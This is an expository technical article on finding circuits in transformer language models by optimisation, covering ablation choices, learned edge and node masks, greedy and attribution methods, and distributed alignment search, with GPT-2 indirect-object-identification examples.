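# Finding mechanisms in neural networks by optimisation

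## What the search looks for and how it is set up

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights without recording what any of them is for, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a network does something like complete a sentence. They produced the first detailed explanations by hand, switching off one part of a network after another and watching the output. A newer family of methods automates some of this work with an optimiser. The researcher defines a score for how well a candidate piece of the network accounts for the behaviour, then improves the score using gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The researcher interprets the solution as the mechanism.

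Before running most of these methods, researchers divide the network into parts, choose a behaviour to explain, and decide how to switch parts off and how to measure the change in output.

### The network as a graph

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers have several heads, which copy information between token positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between the attention layers process each position separately. Finally, the network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

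Each layer adds its output to a running total, and every later layer reads from that total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. If $y_0$ is the vector for the input and $f_i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes, the output of layer $i$ is

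$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big).$$

Layer 10 receives the output of layer 2 as a separate term in the sum, so an experimenter can change that term and leave the others alone. In effect, every layer is directly connected to every later layer. The heads inside an attention layer behave the same way, because each adds its own output to the stream independently of the other heads.

The nodes of the computational graph are the model's components, and an edge carries one node's output to another node's input. The usual test bed is still GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in it (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits) and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges partly because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head reads from, and the value determines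 what it copies. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists coarser and finer options, down to single neurons or a separate node for each token position.

A circuit is a part of this graph that is claimed to produce a given behaviour, though definitions differ slightly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. An experiment can directly check whether a subgraph meets the second definition. It is harder to check whether a subgraph is responsible for the behaviour, which is what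 people usually want to know.

### A running example: which name comes next?

Wang and colleagues introduced the task that most later papers use, indirect object identification (IOI). In one example, the input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

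To finish this sentence, a network must also use some English grammar and have some reason to expect a name. Researchers who want to isolate how it chooses between the names therefore pair each sentence with a counterfactual input, a copy with one thing changed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replace the repeated name with the other one, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" the right answer. The length, grammar and vocabulary stay the same, so any difference between the network's activations on the two sentences must come from which name was repeated.

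Wang and colleagues instead filled the template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. A head that registers only that a name has been repeated, and not which name, would do the same thing on both sentences of a swapped pair. That comparison would therefore miss the head, while the three-name version would expose it. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they fix one set of pairs for everyone.

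### Switching a part off

Later layers need a number from every part, so an experimenter who removes a part must replace its output with something else. Researchers call this replacement an ablation, and the choice of replacement reflects a view of what it means for the part to be absent. We write $A(x)$ for the part's output on input $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ for the counterfactual input.

| Ablation | Value in place of $A(x)$ | What an absent part is taken to be |
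|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Silent, on the assumption that later layers treat zero as silence |
| Mean | The average of $A$ over a reference set of inputs | A source of its usual background and nothing specific |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for a randomly drawn $x'$ | Ignorant of this input, though still emitting a realistic value |
| Counterfactual | $A(\tilde{x})$ | Ignorant only of the fact on which $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ differ |

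Replacing a part's output with zero is the simplest option and the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is arbitrary and that later nodes may rely on the part's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments, and they used means instead. Using the mean over a reference set removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is outputting, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is outputting a name. They had to average over the three-name sentences because every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, and an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

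Counterfactual ablation has become the common choice. Its main advantage is that it inserts only values the network actually produces, whereas a zero or a mean may be far from anything the later layers received in training. It is also an interchange intervention, because it replaces values in a run on one input with values from a run on another.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of filler matters. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information the part was carrying, from "spoofing", the harm done when the filler misleads later layers, for instance by making them treat the sentence as a different one. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant filler that hurts performance least. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss under this best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% of the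 loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under the mean. All four fillers remove all the information the part carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three to spoofing. If they are right, most of the loss measured in the older ablations was harm done by the filler. Counterfactual ablation was much closer to the best constant, whose loss was 88.9% of the counterfactual loss.

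It also has drawbacks. The two sentences share most of their words, so $A(\tilde{x})$ still contains much information about $x$. Someone must also write a suitable twin for every input. This is easy for a template with two names, but it is unclear what the twin would be for a behaviour such as writing politely.

Experimenters also choose how much to ablate. Overwriting a node sends the replacement value to every later node, while overwriting an edge affects only one recipient. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. A test can also inflate a circuit's score by preserving every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes when the search selected only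 some of those edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this error raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points when they tested the Pythia models, a family of open language models, on copying token sequences.

### The problem in symbols

Let $G$ be the set of all edges and $C$ a subset of them, the candidate circuit. Write $p_G(y \mid x)$ for the full network's probabilities for the next token $y$, and $p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})$ for the probabilities when the network runs on $x$ but every edge outside $C$ carries its value from $\tilde{x}$. The search is for the smallest circuit whose output stays close to the full network's:

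$$\min_{C \subseteq G} |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The expectation is an average over the pairs of inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) make the same trade-off between size and closeness, but they instead fix the fraction of edges to remove and minimise the divergence.

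$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which measures how poorly the distribution $q$ approximates $p$ and is zero only when the two are identical. If the full network is certain of "Mary" and the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of one half each, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which Bhaskar and colleagues take as the value for guessing between the names. Because the measure covers the whole distribution, it also penalises a circuit that picks the right name with more confidence than the full network.

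Nobody can solve this by trying every candidate, because there are too many and testing each one takes at least one run of the network. Each edge is either in or out, so $n$ edges give $2^n$ circuits. For GPT-2 small, that number has more than 9,600 digits. Bhaskar and colleagues also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Its graph has about 3.88 million edges by their rounding, so the number of circuits has over a million digits. Knowing the circuit's size in advance would hardly help. One circuit they found in CodeLlama-13B has 1,041 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,041 edges from that graph still has more than 4,000 digits.

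Testing edges one at a time is feasible in a small model, but it can mislead because the effect of removing one part depends on which others are present. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads they had identified as writing the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this work compensated. A greedy search, such as the ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges in turn and discards some, so each decision depends on which edges remain. In one of their experiments, visiting the edges in a different order changed the result. Gradient methods replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to keep each edge with a continuous number, so that all the edges can be adjusted together.

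### Faithfulness, necessity and minimality

Faithfulness is closeness of output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Two ways of putting it on a scale are common. Mueller and colleagues use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated, so that 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the full network. Khadka uses one minus the circuit's KL divergence, taken as a share of the divergence with every edge cut. The two can disagree. GPT-2 small contains heads that push *against* the right name in IOI, and a circuit that omits them may score above 1 on the ratio precisely because it performs the task better than the network does. On the KL scale the same omission counts as an error. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat "which parts help?" and "which parts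 matter at all, for better or worse?" as separate goals with separate metrics. To explain a network's actual behaviour, mistakes included, one needs the second.

Testing for necessity reverses the experiment by ablating the circuit, keeping the rest of the network, and measuring how much the behaviour suffers. Minimality requires that nothing in the circuit is superfluous. In a weak form, this means that removing any single part reduces faithfulness; in the strongest form, it means that no smaller circuit anywhere in the graph is equally faithful.

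A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, side by side and answers correctly if either succeeds.

- $C_1$ alone is faithful, and nothing in it is superfluous. It is not necessary, since $C_2$ carries on when $C_1$ is gone.
- $C_1$ and $C_2$ together are faithful and necessary. They fail the plain test of minimality, because either half can go.

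Wang and colleagues deal with this by loosening minimality, so that a part belongs in the circuit if removing it matters once some other set of parts has been removed. They also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the network should behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. $C_1$ fails that test, since removing all of it leaves an empty circuit but a working network. A full check of completeness, though, means testing every subset of the circuit, so the number of checks is again exponential. The objective in the previous section rewards faithfulness and small size but has no term for completeness, so optimising it on this network would return $C_1$ or $C_2$ without revealing that the other exists.

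### What the optimiser can adjust

The formula above most literally describes a search over masks, in which each node, edge or weight gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep, and the optimiser adjusts those numbers. A search over directions takes the activation vector at one place in the network and looks for directions in it that behave like a chosen variable, such as the position of the repeated name, when their values are copied from one input to another. The main example is distributed alignment search (DAS). A search over weights splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and favours splits in which any one input needs only a few pieces. A search over inputs keeps the network fixed and changes the input until a chosen neuron or direction responds strongly, in the hope that the resulting input shows what that neuron or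 direction detects.

Three of the searches look for something small, measured in edges, dimensions or pieces of weight, and the input search has no exact equivalent. All four assume, in some form, that a small part which reproduces the behaviour is the part the network uses to produce it. Ablation gives this assumption some support, because it is an intervention and shows that the part can produce the behaviour when little else is available. It does not by itself show that the intact network relies on that part. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues advise against treating any single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism.

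## Searching for a subnetwork by learning masks

A part with a mask of 1 works as usual, and a part with a mask of 0 is replaced by its ablation value. If the mask is between 0 and 1, later layers receive a blend of the two. The network's output varies smoothly with every mask, so gradient descent can adjust the masks while the network's weights stay frozen. The obvious method is to start with every mask near 1 and minimise the KL divergence from the full network plus a small penalty on the sum of the masks.

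Penalising the sum of the masks can go wrong in two ways. First, a mask may settle at a fraction such as 0.3. The head then still sends a weakened signal, which later layers may be able to use, so we can't tell whether the head belongs to the circuit. Second, the penalty is the same for ten masks at 0.1 as for one mask at 1, even though ten parts are still in use. The researcher wants to limit the number of nonzero masks, known as the L0 norm. But this number doesn't change until a mask reaches exactly zero, so it provides no gradient for gradient descent to follow.

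### Random gates

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, dealt with both problems by using the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma had devised for training sparse networks. Each mask becomes a random gate, and the optimiser adjusts a location parameter $\theta_i$ that sets how likely the gate is to be open. At every training step the program draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes

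$$S_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}+\theta_i\Big)\right),\qquad Z_i=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ S_i(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly $S_i$ concentrates near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches the range to run from $\gamma=-0.1$ to $\zeta=1.1$, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the mask $Z_i$ is often exactly 0 or 1.

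Take a temperature of 2/3 and a noise draw of 0.5, for which the logarithm is zero.

| $\theta$ | $S$ | After stretching | Mask $Z$ | Chance that the mask is not 0 | Chance that it is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The last two columns cover all possible draws and show why the gates need noise. In the first and third rows the mask is clipped, so a small change in $\theta$ would not change it, and this draw gives no gradient from the network's output. Other draws at the same $\theta$ can give one. At $\theta=2$, about 37% of draws land strictly between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can still close an open gate that should be closed.

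The chance of a non-zero mask supplies the missing gradient for the count. A mask is above zero whenever $S_i$ exceeds $0.1/1.2$, and working back through the sigmoid gives the probability of that as $\sigma\big(\theta_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\big)$, which is $\sigma(\theta_i+1.60)$ with these settings. Averaged over all $d$ gates, this is the expected fraction of parts in use:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\Big(\theta_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big).$$

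Cao and colleagues minimise the prediction error plus $\lambda R(\theta)$. They keep $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and hold it at its final value for the last quarter.

Cao and colleagues used a method they called subnetwork probing to find out what a language model had learned about grammar. The usual test trains a small classifier on the model's activations, but the classifier may learn the grammar itself instead of detecting what the model learned. A mask is less likely to do this because it can only remove parts of the model. They masked weights in BERT, a language model from 2018, by setting the removed ones to zero, and trained an output layer alongside the masks for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. The masks covered 72 weight matrices containing about 42 million weights. Each gate in a mask could control a single weight,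 all the weights of a neuron or an entire matrix. Even with one gate per matrix, which allowed only 72 yes-or-no choices, the subnetworks tagged and parsed with high accuracy.

### Edge Pruning, step by step

A subnetwork of weights reveals little about which components send information to which others, so Bhaskar and colleagues put the gates on the edges of the computational graph.

Their method, Edge Pruning, first runs the frozen network on the counterfactual input $\tilde{x}$ and stores every node's output $\tilde{y}_j$. It then runs the network on the real input $x$. With $z_{ji}$ as the mask on the edge from node $j$ to node $i$, node $i$ receives

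$$\sum_{j}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big),$$

where the sum covers the embedded input and every earlier node. An edge with a mask of 0.7 carries 70% of the real value and 30% of the counterfactual one.

A single residual stream can't give each node its own blend of real and counterfactual outputs, since layer 10 may need the real output of layer 2 while layer 11 needs the counterfactual one. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the stream with a list of all earlier outputs and add up a separate blend for each node. The list takes much more memory, which is the main drawback of working with edges.

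The loss has two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the full network and the masked one. The second steers the sparsity $s$, the fraction of edges removed, towards a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Training adjusts the masks to reduce this term, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase it. If the sparsity is below the target, both multipliers grow, which strengthens the push to remove edges. If it is above the target, $\lambda_1$ falls again. On GPT-2 small, the target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the network loses its least useful edges early, while many others remain. Runs usually end with sparsity slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set the target above 1, even though sparsity cannot exceed 1.

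With edge masks alone, the search had trouble reaching high sparsity, so the researchers added a mask for each node and multiplied it into the masks of all the edges leaving that node. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of later heads separately, and setting its node mask to zero removes them all at once.

After training, Edge Pruning sets each fractional mask to 0 or 1 to produce a circuit. The share of edges it keeps is the average of all the masks. If the average is 0.03, a binary search finds the threshold above which 3% of the masks lie, and those masks become 1 and the rest 0. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

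A run on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes on one GPU, and each run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 of them. To see how much chance matters, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 searches with 12 random starts per task. The circuits were almost equally sparse and faithful each time, but their edges differed. For a typical pair, the edges common to both made up 50 to 70% of all the edges found in either. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of its edges with the other, so we can't tell from a single run which of the remaining edges the behaviour requires.

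### Masks that stay binary during training

Hard concrete gates give an accurate gradient, but for a network whose mask is partly fractional. Other methods run the network with strictly binary masks throughout and use an approximate gradient.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI take this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, then searched them for the parts that perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a parameter $\tau$ between −1 and 1 and is on only when $\tau$ is positive.

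The slope of this step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. In the backward pass, Gao and colleagues replace it with a surrogate gradient, the bell-shaped slope of a sigmoid, which peaks at $\tau=0$. Nodes close to the switching point move most, and the gradient roughly estimates the effect of flipping them. The loss is the task error plus a fixed penalty for each node that is on.

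They also tried hard concrete gates, which did no better than the step function. The step function needed so much tuning that they ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task, adjusting the settings as they went. The early rounds generally gave poor results and the last ones far better results. An untuned search may therefore make a task appear to require a much larger circuit than it does.

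DiscoGP, from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), combines the two ideas. It draws a random score for each mask, much like $S_i$ above, and rounds it to 0 or 1 for the forward pass. The backward pass skips the rounding and uses the gradient of the score. DiscoGP masks both weights and edges, alternating between the two.

Their loss also has an unusual third term. The first two terms favour circuits that perform the task and are small. The third applies to the *complement*, the network with the circuit removed, and penalises it unless it gives every possible answer equal probability. This favours circuits that are necessary in the sense that the rest of the network can't do the task without them. If a network ran two identical circuits side by side, this is the only method here that would favour keeping both.

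### Greedy removal and attribution

Such duplicates also show what the faster or simpler alternatives miss. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough. With masks $z_1$ and $z_2$, the strength of the behaviour is

$$b=1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2),$$

so $b$ is 1 if either mask is 1 and falls to 0 only when both are 0.

ACDC, the greedy algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's value in turn with its counterfactual value, and removes the edge if the chosen measure changes by less than a threshold. In the example, it removes the first edge it visits, because the other compensates for the loss, and must then keep the second. No test accounts for later removals, and the algorithm never revisits a decision. Many removals that each cause a loss below the threshold can also add up to a large loss.

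Attribution patching doesn't remove anything during scoring. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the output:

$$\text{score}=\big(A(\tilde{x})-A(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial A},$$

where $m$ is usually a logit difference. A few passes through the network score every edge, and the researcher keeps the highest. But the slope describes the intact network. In the example, the slope of $b$ with respect to $z_1$ is $1-z_2$, which is zero while the second edge is in place. Both edges score zero, both go, and the behaviour goes with them. A later variant averages the slope at several points between the counterfactual and the real activations. If both edges move together along that path, each scores 0.5, and the method notices them.

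| Method | What it keeps of two interchangeable edges |
|---|---|
| Attribution from a single gradient | Neither |
| ACDC | Whichever it tests last |
| Learned masks with a size penalty | One, depending on the noise and the starting point |
| The same with a loss on the complement | Both, if that loss carries enough weight |

Learned masks do better than a single gradient here because the gradient changes during the search. The size penalty lowers both masks a little. The lower $z_2$ gets, the more $b$ depends on $z_1$, and vice versa, so once chance makes one mask lower than the other, the lower one falls to 0 and the other rises back to 1. The optimiser therefore responds to interactions, but only at the mask values it passes through during the search.

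Speed is the main argument for attribution. When Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on 200 IOI sentences, attribution took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. But with 100,000 sentences, attribution was slower than Edge Pruning. It took about 3.4 hours because it has to process every sentence, while Edge Pruning still took under an hour because they had fixed its number of training steps. They suggest running attribution first to shrink the graph, then learning masks on what is left.

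### What the circuit has to match

The mask searches above define success differently. Edge Pruning matches the full network's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Subnetwork probing and the search of Gao and colleagues reward the correct answer. DiscoGP rewards whichever answer the full network would give, right or wrong.

Yu and colleagues argue that matching the whole output distribution is a mistake. A circuit for choosing between two names need not reproduce the probabilities the network gives to thousands of other words, and penalising it for failing to do so diverts the optimisation from the task. This is a fair point about unrelated words, but rewarding only the answer lets the masks make the network better at the task than it originally was.

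The clearest case is *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), which applied DiscoGP to Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that turns recorded speech into vectors. A simple classifier on top of the intact network identified the vowel in a syllable 55% of the time. With masks inside the network, accuracy rose to 86%. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the masks is a mild form of further training, and that the masks may also remove noisy signals. Either way, a subnetwork that far outperforms the intact network is a poor description of how the intact network did the task. It shows that the network already had the parts needed for the higher accuracy, which is closer to what Cao and colleagues set out to test.

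In language models too, two circuits can agree on nearly every answer while only one of them closely matches the full network's output distribution. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on IOI in GPT-2. The DiscoGP circuit gave the right name 93% of the time and the Edge Pruning circuit 95%, but the KL divergence from the full network was 6.7 for DiscoGP and 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Some of that gap may come from the different ablations the two methods use.

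Haider and colleagues put both goals in the loss. One term is the KL divergence. The other penalises the subnetwork until the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a set margin, and is zero from then on. This limits how much the subnetwork can lower the loss by being more confident than the original model.

### What stands in for a removed part

The choice of ablation matters more in a search than in a single experiment, because the optimiser has thousands of steps to exploit its weaknesses. Haider and colleagues object to zeros and means because the masks may pick out a combination of parts that solves the task only when the removed parts are set to those unnatural values. They argue that counterfactual values are a much stricter test. If the removed parts are all processing a sentence whose right answer is "John", the circuit has to produce "Mary" while they push the output towards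 "John".

Yu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and defend zero ablation, which they regard as the strictest test. They measured how similar the values on GPT-2's edges were before and after ablation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The average was 0.996 for IOI sentences and their counterfactuals, and 0.597 for an entirely different sentence. With counterfactuals, an edge that the search has supposedly cut therefore still carries almost everything it carried before. But the measurement doesn't show whether what remains has anything to do with the names. Most of it may be the words and grammar that the two sentences share.

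Gao and colleagues give an example in which the information that counterfactual ablation leaves in place clearly matters. In one of their tasks, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must continue the code to fit that type when the variable's name appears again. Part of the mechanism copies the name to where the model needs it. Because both programs in a pair use the same name, counterfactual ablation doesn't change the copied value, and the search can discard this part without hurting performance. Gao and colleagues therefore used averages over the whole training distribution, which do remove the name. In their early experiments, counterfactual values made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying to read.

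A circuit found with counterfactual ablation therefore explains how the network uses the one fact that differs between the two inputs, but not the rest of the processing.

Li and Janson would let the optimiser choose the filler as well. Their optimal ablation replaces a part $A$ with the least harmful constant, the one they used as a yardstick for the other fillers:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

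where $M(x)$ is the full network's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm, and the proof is short. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average is never below its smallest member. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all covered.

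Li and Janson combine this filler with their own mask search, uniform gradient sampling, which trains a gate for each edge and works with any measure of performance. The objection to means applies at least as strongly to their constants. A fitted constant contains no information about the input, but gradient descent has tuned it to make the surviving parts perform well, and it may be far from any value the network produces.

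Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, built on that search to translate transformers into programs. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first rewrite a small trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program. Its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every route through the residual stream becomes a variable. They then prune the program with gates trained on the KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty. Wherever they remove an input, they absorb a constant into the next operation. The full program would be too large to handle, so they unfold and prune it in stages.

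### How small, and in what units

With a size penalty of $\lambda$ per part, the search tends to drop any part whose removal raises the loss by less than $\lambda$, including parts with a real but slight role. When Cao and colleagues wanted the smallest subnetworks, they tried four values of $\lambda$ up to 125 and took the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully retrained model. Bhaskar and colleagues instead fix the number of edges and accept whatever faithfulness results. Gao and colleagues fix the loss, usually at 0.15 (about 86% probability on the right answer), and let the size vary. Researchers choose these numbers rather than deriving them from the network, so the number of edges a behaviour appears to involve depends on how much inaccuracy they accept.

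The size of a subnetwork depends on what is counted. Yu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits in three ways. Masks on weights alone kept only 1.87% of the weights but 94% of the nodes and every edge, so the graph was hardly simpler. Masks on edges alone kept 2.97% of the edges and all the weights inside each component. Masks on both kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. The loss for this joint search has no term for connectedness, so they finish by deleting any part that is no longer on a path from input to output.

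Finer units give a more detailed explanation, but the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Wei and colleagues found that DiscoGP's edge search would not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards. To save memory, they leave many of the long-range connections unmasked or cut them in advance. The most drastic version of this halved vowel accuracy in one of their networks.

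Haider and colleagues mask nodes instead of edges, at several scales in one run: attention and MLP blocks, heads, and individual neurons. Removing a block also removes the neurons inside it. Without edges, they don't need the separated residual stream, so their search used between a third and an eleventh of the memory of earlier methods and could handle Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a single 40-gigabyte GPU. On IOI they removed half the MLP blocks and most of the neurons, whereas the Edge Pruning circuit still involved every MLP. However, the resulting list of nodes doesn't show which of them interact.

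### From fractions to a yes or no

When a search uses fractional masks, the circuit to be explained is the network left after rounding the trained masks to 0 or 1. Rounding can change which components the network includes and how it behaves.

With the settings of the earlier table, a hard concrete gate that ends training at $\theta=-1$ has a mask of about 0.12 on the middle noise draw. Haider and colleagues keep a gate if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. The probability here is 0.65, so they would keep the part and set its mask to 1, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 applied to the middle draw would discard it. The optimiser was not reducing the loss of either version. This matters less when more masks finish near 0 or 1.

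Some methods deliberately push mask values towards 0 or 1. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027; first released in September 2026) adds a penalty for each mask value $v$ proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. It uses three values per node instead of one: the probabilities that the node is unimportant, that it mainly passes information along, or that it transforms it. It distinguishes the last two by measuring how much a node changes the pattern of similarities between tokens. Training alternates between choosing the nodes and assigning these roles. The roles are much coarser than the ones researchers work out by hand. For a single neuron, which outputs one number per token, the similarity measure depends only on that number's sign.

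Using binary masks during training avoids the jump, but researchers must still decide where to stop. Gao and colleagues found that runs sometimes ended with far more or far fewer nodes switched on than the circuit needed to reach the target loss, so they searched for the needed number separately. The resulting circuits often had badly calibrated probabilities, which they corrected by fitting a scale and a shift to the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this is legitimate in general. The correction adds only two numbers, but these belong to neither the circuit nor the network, and the loss reported for the circuit is measured with the correction applied.

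## Searching for directions in a network's activations

Mask searches keep or remove parts defined in advance, such as heads, edges or neurons, but the information a researcher is looking for may not have a part to itself. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so it can use a weighted sum of many neurons as well as a single one, and training does not require each variable to have its own neuron. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for separating the concepts stored in a language model, starts from the observation that individual neurons help to represent several concepts at once.

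Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers use their sum for one purpose and their difference for another. The sum then lies along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the difference lies at right angles to it. The activations are (3, 1) on one input, called the base, and (0, 2) on another, called the source. We want to give the base run the source's sum without changing the base's difference, so the sum should become 2 and the difference should stay at 2.

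| Copied from the source | Resulting activations | Sum (should be 2) | Difference (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| The component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The base's component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is (2, 2), and the source's is (1, 1). Replacing the first with the second gives (3, 1) − (2, 2) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). Fractional masks on the neurons can't produce this point, because any blend of the two runs leaves the second neuron between 1 and 2 rather than at 0.

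### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a hypothesis about what the network computes, written as a small algorithm with named variables. In the paper's main experiment, a network receives two pairs of objects, $w, x$ and $y, z$, and has to answer True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether $w=x$ (*left*) and whether $y=z$ (*right*), then checks whether the two agree, but a network could get every answer right without computing either variable.

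The algorithm predicts what should happen if *left* takes its value from another input. Suppose the base input is (A, B, C, C), where *left* is false and *right* is true, and the source input is (D, D, E, F), where *left* is true and *right* is false. The correct answer for both inputs is False. If *left* is copied from the source into the base, both variables are true and the answer should be True. A set of directions that encoded only the source's final answer would fail this test, because that answer is False.

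To run the same experiment on the network, DAS does the following:

1. It runs the network on the source $s$ and stores the activation vector $h(s)$ at a chosen layer.
2. It runs the network on the base $b$ as far as the same layer, which gives $h(b)$.
3. It multiplies both vectors by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the coordinate axes but preserves lengths and angles.
4. It replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, then undoes the rotation.
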